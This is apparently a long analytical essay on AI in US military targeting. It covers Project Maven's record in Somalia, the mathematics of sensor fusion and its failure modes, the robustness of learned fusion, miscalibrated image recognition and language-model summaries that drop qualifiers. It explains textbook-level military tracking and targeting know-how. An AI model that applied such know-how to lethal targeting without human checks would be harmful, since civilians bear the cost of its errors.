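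According to a similar claim, the number of targets handled in a day rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 after language models were added to the system. This figure also measures throughput, and its meaning depends on what counts as handling a target, which could be anything from opening a file to approving a strike. If 20 people were on duty at all times and each target needed one person's attention, the average time available per target would fall from about 29 minutes at 1,000 targets a day to just under six at 5,000.

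The number of errors depends on volume as well as accuracy. If 5% of entries are wrong, a system that handles 1,000 a day produces 50 wrong entries, and one that handles 5,000 produces 250. If the language models also improved the checking enough to cut the error rate to 2%, the larger system would still produce 100 wrong entries a day, twice as many as the smaller one. An official's claim that the software had made targeting more accurate and a human rights group's claim that more mistakes were happening could therefore both be true.

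### Somalia before and after Maven

That distinction between the rate of harm and its total is needed to interpret the most direct public evidence about results. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, November 2026), written for *The Intercept* in collaboration with Airwars, examined American strikes in Somalia. The journalist Katrina Manson had established in her book *Project Maven* that the programme's algorithms reached Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after.

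The counts come from Airwars, whose record covers every known American air and ground action in Somalia since 2007. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars draws on official statements, local and international news, photographs, social media posts and military documents obtained under freedom-of-information law. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the study's main figures. The deaths per 100 strikes and the last column are calculated from them.

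| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes (minimum) | 39 | 52 | 1.3 times |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, but the evidence for that rise is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, the difference could easily arise by chance.

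American policy changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more extensively. The Intercept (2025) links a tripling of attacks in Somalia to the relaxed rules and does not mention AI. The timing supports that explanation, because strikes surged from April 2017, about eight months before the algorithms reached Baledogle. The looser rules were in force for about a third of the study's first period and all of its second.

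Shabibi's comparison cannot separate these causes, so it doesn't show that Maven caused the extra deaths. Separating them would require comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The article names the rival causes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. Maven may have contributed to the deaths, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster and the number of strikes did rise. It may equally have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have led to. The study does show that civilian harm in Somalia did not fall after the algorithms were introduced.

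The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely American actions killed between 91 and 167 civilians, counting only incidents that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars graded the reporting as fair. The minimum of 91 is lower than the 104 deaths in the study's two periods combined, so the study probably used updated records or included some incidents with weaker support. US forces have confirmed five deaths, so an evaluation that relied on the military's own count would have had almost nothing to compare.

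The study's second period also ended in December 2019, eight months before XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven Smart System. The study therefore covers early image-recognition models. By Manson's account, their accuracy in unfamiliar terrain was poor, though their training data included thousands of hours of video from Somalia. A study of Somalia in 2018 can't show whether today's platform produces better or worse results.

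A strike in Syria shows how a correct detection can contribute to harm. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, most surveillance was trained on his compound near the village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to a survivor named Barakat, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. A person made that judgement during a raid, but the commander would not have known about the vehicle without the software.

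### The argument that these tools protect civilians

A Palantir spokesperson, replying to questions about the Somalia study, called Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians. The company has made this a theme of its public case, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) presents it as preparation for the company's challenge in a divided Washington. The argument could be right despite the commercial motive, and a better version of it doesn't depend on the company's word.

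The argument for these tools begins with the mistakes people make without them. NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and an American aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Both happened before Project Maven existed, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite them as examples of errors that persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. They point out that air planners still keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, so different headquarters may work from different versions. If one office removes a building from its list because a clinic has moved in, another may still list it as a target. A single shared list would eliminate that kind of error, which they say risks harm to civilians and strikes on friendly forces. Software also doesn't tire, and the capability used to find Barakat's vehicle could find a family car approaching a building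 in the minute before a strike.

These mechanisms are plausible, and the one about shared lists is hard to dispute, but evidence of results is lacking. Shabibi found nothing to support the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, although with so little disclosed, a moderate benefit might not have been visible. The mechanisms also work only if commanders choose to use the software in that way. A shared list protects the clinic only if somebody enters the correction, and the search for approaching cars protects a family only if the workflow includes a last look and the commander is willing to call off the strike.

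The time that the software saves may or may not benefit civilians. A headquarters that used to check 100 targets a day could use Maven to check the same 100 far more thoroughly, or to check 1,000 as quickly as possible. To find out whether civilians benefited, a researcher would need to know how many targets staff rejected after review and how long they spent on each, and would need an honest count of the dead.

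## How sensor reports are combined into one picture, and how the picture goes wrong

The tracks and targets that staff review come from fusion systems. Most of these systems align the sensors, predict where each known object should be by now, decide which new reports belong to which object, and update each object's position and identity, in roughly that order. The mathematics is old and works well when its assumptions hold, but when one fails, the system usually still produces a position, an identity and a margin of error that look just like good ones.

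### From separate reports to one track

The first step is registration, which places each sensor's reports on a shared map. A radar measures an object's distance and direction from its own antenna, so the system needs to know exactly where the radar stands, which way it faces and what time its clock shows. *Radar networks* (2020), a review of systems that link several radars, lists unsynchronised clocks among the causes of registration error. If a radar's clock is off by one second, an aircraft flying at 400 knots appears about 200 metres from its true position.

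Ordinary measurement noise scatters reports on both sides of the truth, so it largely cancels over many reports. A registration error is a bias that pushes every report from a sensor the same way. To find it, engineers commonly track the same aircraft with two radars and subtract one radar's positions from the other's. The average difference shows how far the two radars are misaligned. But an error that both radars share disappears in the subtraction, so finding it takes an outside reference, such as an aircraft that reports its own satellite-navigation position.

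Next, the system predicts where each track will be when the new report arrives. Reports from a rotating radar may arrive ten seconds apart, and in that time the aircraft covers two kilometres. The simplest prediction adds the last estimated velocity, multiplied by the elapsed time, to the last position. The system must also widen the margin of error, because the velocity was an estimate and the pilot may have turned. Error here means one standard deviation, roughly the typical size of a miss. Suppose the last position had an error of 0.1 km, the uncertain velocity adds 0.2 km over the ten seconds, and the designers allow another 0.2 km for manoeuvres. The squares of independent errors add, so the predicted position has an error of √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.3 km.

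A new sweep of the radar then brings a batch of reports, and the system has to match them to its tracks. It begins with gating, which throws out pairings too unlikely to be worth considering. Bailey, Upcroft and Durrant-Whyte (2006), in *Validation Gating for Non-Linear Non-Gaussian Target Tracking*, set out the standard test. The system keeps a report if its squared distance from the prediction falls below a threshold:

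d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ)

Here z is the reported position, written as a column of two numbers (say, kilometres east and kilometres north), and ẑ is the position that the system predicted. The difference between them is called the residual. The superscript T turns the column into a row, so the product is a single number, d². S is the covariance matrix of the residual, and S⁻¹ is its inverse. The covariance matrix contains the squared error expected in each direction and a measure of how much errors in the two directions vary together. Bailey and colleagues compute S as HPHᵀ + R, where P is the covariance of the track's predicted state, H is the matrix that converts that state into what the sensor would measure, and R is the covariance of the sensor's noise.

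S⁻¹ converts the distance from kilometres to units of expected error. If S is right and the errors follow the normal bell curve, 99% of correct reports in two dimensions have a d² below 9.21. With the predicted error of 0.3 km and a sensor error of 0.4 km, each the same in both directions, S has 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 in each place on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A report 1.2 km east and 0.5 km north of the prediction gives d² = 1.44/0.25 + 0.25/0.25 = 6.76, so the system keeps it. A report 1.6 km due east gives 10.24, so the system discards it. Here the gate is a circle with a radius of about 1.5 km.

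The 99% is the share of the track's true reports that the gate keeps, not the chance that a report inside the gate belongs to the track. Bailey and colleagues stress that the gate provides no statistical measure for rejecting false associations. A flock of birds or an airliner inside the circle passes the test as easily as the right aircraft.

Association then assigns the surviving reports to tracks. *A crash course in basic single-scan target tracking (abridged)* (2018), a tutorial for radar engineers, shows that giving each track its nearest report can assign one report to two tracks. Suppose the first track has a d² of 1 to report X and 6 to report Y, while the second track has 2 to X and 3 to Y. Both are nearer to X. A better method adds up the d² values for each complete pairing and picks the lower total. Giving X to the first track and Y to the second totals 1 + 3 = 4, while the reverse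 totals 6 + 2 = 8, so the system picks the first pairing. By the tutorial's calculation, 3,000 tracks and 3,000 reports can be paired in about 4 × 10⁹¹³⁰ ways, but efficient algorithms find the best pairing from the nine million individual distances.

The best pairing can still be wrong. If S is the same for every comparison and there are no false echoes or missed aircraft, the pairing with the lower total in the example is e^((8 − 4)/2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. There is therefore a roughly 12% chance that the system has swapped the two aircraft's reports. A system that commits to one pairing updates both tracks as if that chance were zero.

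A fusion system updates a position by taking a weighted average. Radar A reads 10.0 km with an error of 0.1 km, and radar B reads 10.4 km with an error of 0.2 km. Inverse-variance weighting gives each reading a weight of one divided by its squared error, so A gets 100 and B gets 25. The combined estimate is (100 × 10.0 + 25 × 10.4)/125 = 10.08 km. Its stated error is √(1/125), or 0.09 km, which is smaller than either radar's error. If the radars' errors are independent, this improvement is real, and it is the main reason to fuse positions. The Kalman filter, the standard tracking algorithm, uses the same principle to combine a track's predicted position with each new report.

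Suppose both radars read 0.5 km too far because their crews relied on the same faulty survey mark. The corrected readings would be 9.5 and 9.9 km, which combine to 9.58 km, but the system still shows 10.08 km with a stated error of 0.09 km. Fusion has reduced the stated error but not the bias, which is now more than five times as large. With a hundred radars as good as A, all with the same bias, the stated error would fall to 0.01 km, but the estimate would still be about 0.5 km too far.

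The system estimates an aircraft's identity with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The rule is simplest in odds. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such a report occurs when the aircraft is hostile than when it isn't. If a classifier labels 75% of hostile aircraft and 15% of all others as "fighter", the ratio for that label is 5. If one in ten aircraft in the area is hostile, the prior odds are 1:9. A "fighter" report changes them to 5:9, a probability of 5/14, or 36%, so the aircraft is still probably not hostile.

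### When the alignment is wrong

If a crew sets a radar's north 1° off, every object 100 km away appears about 1.7 km to one side (100 km × tan 1°). With the 1.5 km gate radius from the earlier example, the radar's reports of an aircraft fall outside the gate of that aircraft's track. The system treats them as a new object and starts a second track, so the screen shows two aircraft where there is one. If the IFF reply attaches only to the first track, the second looks like an unidentified companion. The displaced reports may also fall inside another aircraft's gate, and the system then adds false positions to that aircraft's track.

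At 10 km, the same 1° error shifts a report by only about 170 metres, so a crew that checks the radar against something nearby may not notice it. Iranian investigators gave a misaligned radar as one cause of the shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. Registration software can help, but to measure the difference between two radars, the system must first match their reports of the same aircraft, which the misalignment makes difficult. Widening the gate would admit the displaced reports but also more strays, because doubling the gate's radius quadruples its area.

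### Wrong associations and swapped identities

Association errors are most likely when objects fly close together or false echoes are common. They also increase when the bell-curve assumption fails, as it often does with passive sensors, which measure an object's direction but not its distance. In a simulation by Bailey and colleagues, a sensor took one bearing on a target at an unknown distance and then moved. A gate built around the most likely next readings accepted only bearings between −10° and just under 0°. If the target had been 50 metres away, which the first bearing allowed, 95% of its readings would have fallen between −15° and −13°, and the gate would have rejected all of those. Bailey and colleagues conclude that a gate should test whether a report is feasible, regardless of which reading seemed most likely beforehand.

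Some trackers average over the possible pairings of reports and tracks, weighted by probability, instead of choosing one. The best-known version is joint probabilistic data association. But when two aircraft fly side by side, reports from both affect each track, and the two tracks can drift together toward a point between the aircraft. *A Study of JPDA(Joint Probabilistic Data Association) to Decrease Track Coalescence* (2012) treats this merging and track switching as known obstacles to using the method in real time.

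A switch is the harder error to notice. If an airliner and a fighter cross at similar heights, the system may exchange their reports. Each track still follows a real aircraft, both positions are accurate, and nothing on the screen jumps. But the label "civil airliner", with all the evidence that supported it, is now attached to the fighter, and the fighter's label is attached to the airliner. Labels can also move without any tracking error, because people refer to tracks by number and the numbers can change, as one did during the *Vincennes* engagement. Other trackers keep several explanations open until later reports favour one. This reduces switches, but the display normally has to show a single explanation in the meantime.

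### Old records and missing links

When the track of a moving object gets no new reports, its margin of error grows with each prediction, and the system eventually drops it. Database entries for buildings usually don't become less certain or expire in this way, so an entry that reads "barracks" looks as reliable after ten years as it did on the first day. If 3% of sites changed their use each year and the entries were not updated, about a quarter would be wrong after a decade.

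American targeting data has had this problem for years. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) quotes a former senior intelligence official as saying that in the mid-2010s, some data for places the US had long treated as low priority, such as Syria, were found to be 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence services set out to update several thousand outdated targets there, and updating the critical ones took more than a year. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. It is still the authoritative source for target lists and no-strike lists because the shift to its more automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. AI did not cause these problems, but even a sophisticated program that reads MIDB will be working from its outdated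 and mistaken entries.

Missing links between databases have a similar effect. The Los Angeles Times also reports that at least two systems in which analysts record remarks about imagery have historically had no connection to the official targeting database, and that one such unlinked remark preceded the 2026 strike on a school at Minab in Iran. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was also operating without its full data links. A fusion system can't weigh a report it never receives, and on a display the absence of contrary evidence looks the same as agreement. Connecting the databases would help, but it would also create more ways for the same report to arrive twice.

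### One report counted several times

Bayes' rule allows a system to multiply the reports' likelihood ratios only when the reports are independent, given what the aircraft really is. Suppose the odds again start at 1:9 and one report multiplies them by 5. If the system receives copies of that report and treats each as new evidence, it multiplies the odds by 5 each time, so the probability rises without any new information.

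| Times the system counts the report | Odds of "hostile" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1:9 | 10% |
| Once | 5:9 | 36% |
| Twice | 25:9 | 74% |
| Three times | 125:9 | 93% |

The calculation in the last row would be correct for three sensors whose errors were independent, but applied to a single intercepted radio message, it makes a doubtful contact look like a near-certain enemy.

A network can count the same report several times without anyone noticing. Suppose an intercept suggests a hostile aircraft. A ship receives it, marks the track "possibly hostile" and passes the track on. A headquarters ashore adds this to its own assessment and broadcasts the result, which a second ship repeats in its hourly summary. The officer at the end of the chain now has the intercept, the assessment and the summary, in three formats from three senders, and all three draw on the same intercept. Each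 sender has honestly passed on a conclusion, but conclusions are seldom sent with a list of the reports behind them. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) observes that as networked vehicles exchange more estimates, it quickly becomes impossible to track which sensor extracted what. Engineers call the reuse of common information "data incest", and *Decentralized Data Fusion* (Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues) describes data incest as often impossible to trace.

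Position estimates are also affected. *State Estimation* (2026) shows that fusing an estimate with a copy of itself halves the stated variance (the squared error), and warns of circular reasoning when two machines keep exchanging estimates. Suppose two ships start from the same report, with an error of 1 km, and take turns sending each other their latest estimate, which the receiver treats as independent. After six messages the stated error is down to 0.22 km, although no sensor has taken a new measurement. Military data links such as Link 16 guard against this with a rule that only one unit, normally the one with the best data, reports each track. The rule depends on the units recognising that they are following the same object, which misregistration can prevent, and it doesn't cover intelligence that arrives by other routes.

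Reports can overlap without being copies. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), two data streams may reuse the same map or prior assumption, or one may already contain measurements from the other. Two image classifiers that learned from the same pictures will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The textbook recommends comparing residuals with the system's own error estimates. In two dimensions, d² for correct reports should average about 2. If it stays near 6, the system is overconfident because of correlation, bad timing or a wrong noise figure. The check can flag a problem with positions, but it won't identify the cause.

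Where nobody knows how far two estimates overlap, engineers can use covariance intersection, which Noack, Sijs and colleagues trace to a 1997 paper by Julier and Uhlmann. For a single quantity the formulas are:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × (ω × x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) × x₂/P₂)

The two estimates are x₁ and x₂, with variances P₁ and P₂. The combined estimate is x, with variance P. The weight ω is between 0 and 1, and the system usually chooses it to make P small. Ordinary inverse-variance fusion has the same form but gives each estimate a weight of 1. In covariance intersection, the two weights add up to 1, so the system never overcounts evidence that both estimates share.

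In one dimension, covariance intersection gets the smallest P by giving all the weight to the better estimate, so for radars A and B it ignores B and returns 10.0 km with an error of 0.1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a similar example with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Treating them as independent would halve the variance, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

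Covariance intersection is worth using when sensors are good at different things. Radars measure distance more accurately than sideways position. For example, a radar west of an aircraft might have an error of 0.1 km east–west and 1 km north–south, while a radar to the south has those errors reversed. If the two radars' errors were fully independent, combining their reports would give an error of about 0.10 km in both directions. Covariance intersection gives 0.14 km, which is slightly worse but still much better than the 1 km error that either radar alone has in one direction.

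The same sharing of weights can be used to combine reports about identity. If three messages each support a probability of 36%, the cautious combination is also 36%, however many more such messages arrive. That is correct if the messages are copies. If they come from independent sensors, the evidence supports 93%, and a crew that sees 36% may wait too long to defend itself. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* attributes the lost precision to not knowing the correlation, and treats the loss as a reason to measure it. In a military network, that means recording where each report came from, so that the system can remove copies and give independent evidence its full weight.

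Forsling and colleagues state that covariance intersection's guarantee holds only if the error stated for each incoming estimate is at least as large as the real error. If two radars share a 0.5 km bias but each reports an error of 0.1 km, that condition is not met, and the combined estimate has the same 0.5 km bias.

### What learned fusion changes

Engineers wrote every rule described so far. In learned fusion, a neural network learns from examples how to combine sensor data. BEVFusion, a well-established design for self-driving cars, converts camera images and lidar (distance measurements by laser) into separate grids of numbers that each represent the scene from above. It stacks the two grids, and a further network finds the objects. Training sets the equivalents of the gates and sensor weights that engineers would otherwise specify. Such a network can find combinations that no engineer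 thought to write down. For example, a faint radar return and a slight change of texture in an image might together reveal a lorry under a net, when a rule-based system would have discarded each as noise.

Combining camera and lidar data improves BEVFusion's object detection, but it also makes the system dependent on lidar, which its results with both sensors don't reveal. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. BEVFusion scored 0.669 with both sensors, 0.564 with lidar alone and 0.011 with the camera alone, which is practically blind. A modified version, trained on a mix of data with both sensors and data with either one missing, scored 0.674, 0.645 and 0.200 respectively. This suggests that much of the original weakness came from design and training.

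Misalignment was harder to fix. On a broader score that also runs from 0 to 1, BEVFusion fell from 0.703 on clean data to 0.424 under the worst spatial misalignment and 0.468 under the worst time mismatch. The modified version did hardly any better, scoring 0.441 and 0.471. BEVFusion had scored 0.536 with no camera, so two badly misaligned sensors did worse than one good one. That comparison is rough, because the tests altered the raw sensor data and some of the loss may come from shifted lidar points, but it fits what misregistration does to a conventional tracker.

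A sensor can also deliver poor data while still working. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera-and-lidar detector that found cars with an average precision of 85.9 out of 100 in clean conditions. In simulated snow it scored 34.6, although both sensors were still connected, synchronised and calibrated. Adding a module that corrects the degraded features raised the score to 54.7. A different detector, RoboFusion-L, has a published score of 85.3 in the same kind of snow, so a drop that large isn't inevitable.

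Fusion networks differ in which sensor they rely on. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five designs that combine cameras with radar, using eight ways of disturbing the images and three of disturbing the radar data. Disturbing the camera generally did more harm, because these designs depend mainly on it. The study concludes that fusing several sensors doesn't by itself make a system robust, and recommends that future systems estimate each sensor's reliability as they run. A system with two sensors may therefore depend almost entirely on one. The experiments all concern road vehicles at short range, so the scores won't carry over to a warship or a satellite, but the dependence on one sensor could well do so. Armed forces would have to test for it in their own equipment.

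Errors are harder to trace in learned fusion than in a conventional tracker. After an accident with a conventional tracker, an investigator can read in the log, for example, that the system accepted a report because its d² of 8.7 was below the gate of 9.21. A neural network leaves thousands of intermediate numbers with no individual meaning. The module that Thai and colleagues built computes internal weights for its sources, but they caution that these are not a calibrated measure of a sensor's health, so a designer couldn't use them directly to trigger a warning. An investigator can still rerun the event with one sensor removed or shifted, much as Essl and colleagues did in their tests, to find out which input mattered, but this doesn't always explain why it mattered.

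Mixing the two approaches brings back double counting. Suppose a network combines radar and camera data and sends its detections to a conventional tracker that also receives the radar data directly. The radar's errors then enter the track twice, and the tracker treats the two streams as independent unless an engineer has allowed for the overlap.

### What the symbol leaves out

The watch officer from the first section may have two tracks on her screen, each marked as 74% likely to be hostile. The first figure is based on two independent sensors, while the second counts a single intercept twice because it reached the ship by two routes, and should be 36%. The symbols are identical because the display shows only the result of the calculation. That is a reasonable design, since an officer with forty tracks and six minutes can't read covariance matrices.

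Pfaff notes that operators of older command systems build confidence through corroboration, and he argues that AI-enabled systems need designs that make uncertainty visible. An ellipse around each symbol, sized to the stated uncertainty, would expose a noisy sensor or a track that has gone too long without a report. It would not expose the shared survey error, the exchanged labels or the intercept that arrived twice, because in those cases the stated uncertainty is wrong and the ellipse would be small and in the wrong place. To catch such errors, the officer needs to know where the reports behind the symbol came from, including whether two of them came from the same original report.

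## Errors from image recognition and language models

When a fusion system receives the label "launcher" from an image-recognition model, the system's calculations depend on how often such labels are right. People seldom know that rate for the conditions in which the model is used, and the model's confidence score is a poor substitute.

### From pixels to a labelled box

A computer stores a satellite image as a grid of numbers. An object detector passes the grid through many layers of calculations. Early layers respond to edges and patches of texture, and later ones respond to combinations of these, such as a long rectangle with a row of parallel tubes. At many positions in the image, the last layers produce the corners of a possible box and a raw score for each label on the model's list. The software then discards low-scoring boxes and normally keeps only the highest-scoring box where several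 overlap heavily.

Many models turn the totals into scores with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of the results for all the labels. If a box has totals of 4 for "launcher", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "background", the powers are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. "Launcher" therefore scores 54.6/58.3, or 0.94.

This calculation only compares the labels with one another and doesn't test whether the object resembles anything in the training images. A lorry loaded with drainpipes may match "launcher" only weakly, but the score will still be high if it matches every other label much more weakly. Training can exaggerate the scores further, because it keeps pushing the right label's total above the others even after the model labels its training examples correctly. If all three totals doubled, their order would stay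 the same but the score would rise from 0.94 to 0.997. Engineers can correct for this exaggeration by dividing the totals by a constant, chosen so that the scores match the success rate on images held back from training. The correction works only while new images resemble those images.

In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90%, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Daniel Simpson, then a major general in Air Force intelligence, said the model was "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

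Success rates also depend on what counts as a correct box. Engineers usually divide the area that the detector's box shares with the true box by the total area the two cover. If both are ten metres square and the detector's is three metres too far east, they share 70 square metres out of 130, a ratio of 0.54. That passes a common test, which requires 0.5, but fails a stricter one that requires 0.75. A three-metre error hardly matters for counting lorries, but for aiming a weapon at one house in a terrace, it may put the box on the house next door. Astronomers have found that the choice of rules for matching detections to true objects can change results drastically. Stuart Robbins and Rachael Hoover compared eight automated catalogues of lunar craters with one Robbins had compiled by hand, applying the same matching rules to all of them. The Brighter Side of News' *AI can quickly spot and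 catalog lunar craters* reports that nearly all did worse than their published scores, some by more than a factor of ten.

### New terrain, snow and camouflage

A detector learns whatever features help it on its training images, including ones that have nothing to do with the object. If nearly every tank in those images stands on sand, the model may rely partly on the sand to recognise tanks. Katrina Manson told The Wire China that the programme's algorithms performed poorly outside the desert. In the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, and the models failed to recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage.

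The scores recovered after the Americans collected satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and had their suppliers retrain the models. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes retraining overnight, but she told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both accounts could be true if each round of retraining took a night and the models needed many rounds. The delay matters because an army most needs a working detector in the first days of a war, when it has the fewest pictures of that enemy in that place and season.

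To prepare earlier for a war with China, the Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels. Its staff have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognises a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with a single camera, one drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

Some of these errors begin before training, when people label the images. Project Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services. Their work was inconsistent, and some grew so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

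Resolution limits what a model or a person can recover from an image. A lorry eight metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers about 80 pixels if each pixel spans half a metre, but only five if each spans two metres. Five pixels can show that something is there, but not whether it has rocket tubes. A model trained on sharper images may still label the lorry a launcher, because its set of labels may not include one for objects too blurred to identify.

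Camouflage is designed to hide the same details. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting misses more than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. His company builds semi-autonomous drones, so he has no obvious reason to understate what they can do.

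### What the 60% and 84% figures measured

The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The algorithms identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Their rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Tech Brew gives not mistaking a truck for a tree as an example of a correct identification, but this doesn't specify what the testers counted as correct.

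Suppose a set of images contains 100 tanks. One detector draws 100 boxes, 60 of them on tanks, and misses 40 tanks. Another draws 150 boxes, 90 of them on tanks, and misses 10. In both cases 60% of the boxes are correct, so the published percentage would fit either detector, but a commander would want to use them differently.

The comparison with people is also hard to interpret. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no human baseline. The 84% came from analysts working with XVIII Airborne Corps. Unless they and the algorithms examined the same images with the same time limit, the analysts' 24-point lead could reflect an easier test as well as better judgement.

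Earlier figures conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) reports that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time and that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. These accounts probably concern different places and use different definitions of success, so together with the 2024 figure they are not good evidence of a trend.

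Since 2024, officials have made claims about accuracy without publishing comparable scores. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's achievements models that "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The agency also began a pilot scheme to accredit computer-vision models (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024). By 2025 it had written formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk. Accreditation shows that a model met the agency's criteria, but not how accurate it is in conditions such as snow. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven had performed in the war with Iran. Today's models are probably better than those of 2024, since image recognition has improved generally, but the public evidence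 doesn't show by how much.

Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* gives Maven's targeting accuracy in the Iran campaign as about 60% and infers that roughly two in five targets contained serious errors. The 60% appears to be the 2024 figure, quoted without its date. That figure also measures how accurately objects in images were labelled rather than the accuracy of targets, some of which are fixed sites that analysts entered in a database years earlier.

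### Searching more than people can

A detector that is often wrong can still be useful for search. In one case from before Maven that Bateman and Manson discuss, five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Software doesn't get tired, and it can compare every new image of a region with the last one. NGA's director said that computer vision had helped analysts go through 40% more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. That figure measures how much imagery they covered rather than what they found, but reviewing more images gives them more chances to spot a launcher.

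Kraus describes a live American raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, at a time when most of Maven's detections were wrong. In 2022, after the retraining for Ukraine, XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to help pass on as many as 267 possible targets in one day.

A detector with poor accuracy can still make useful finds because people and models tend to miss different things. Suppose an analyst finds 84% of the vehicles in a set of images, a detector finds 60%, and their misses are unrelated. Together they would miss only 0.16 × 0.40, or about 6%. The benefit shrinks if the same snow or netting hides vehicles from both. The analyst must also search the images herself. If she only checks the detector's boxes, the two together can't find more than the detector's 60%, and she may not check those boxes carefully. One officer used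 the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

### What language models add and leave out

Language models are usually used later, when there is text to search or write. According to CSIS, Maven Smart System includes a tool for analysing documents that users upload, another for building assistants that draw on an organisation's own information, and a library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude ranked targets by strategic importance in Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Manson says that language models speed up the work that leads to a decision but don't find the targets in imagery. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Pentagon users went through 20 billion tokens a day during the 38-day air war against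 Iran (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, given the text so far. If that text lacks a fact, the model can still fill the gap with a likely continuation, such as a unit's name or a date that no report contains. Many systems reduce such inventions through retrieval: software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. Retrieval works only if the search finds the right passages, and it does less to prevent the model from omitting information.

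For example, a hypothetical intelligence report reads: "Two-storey building north of the depot, possibly an air-defence command post (single source, 2019). Imagery from 2024 shows market stalls in the yard." A planner asks a language model for one line for a target folder, and the model writes: "The two-storey building north of the depot is an air-defence command post."

This summary would pass a check for invented details, because every noun in it comes from the report. But it omits the market stalls, which suggest that civilians use the site and that its purpose may have changed. It also drops the qualifier "Possibly, single source, 2019", which meant that one source had suggested this use years ago and nobody had confirmed it. The planner now has an unqualified statement in the present tense. If another program summarises the target folder, it will start from that statement, and even a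 careful reader of the second summary will have no reason to suspect that the original was a guess.

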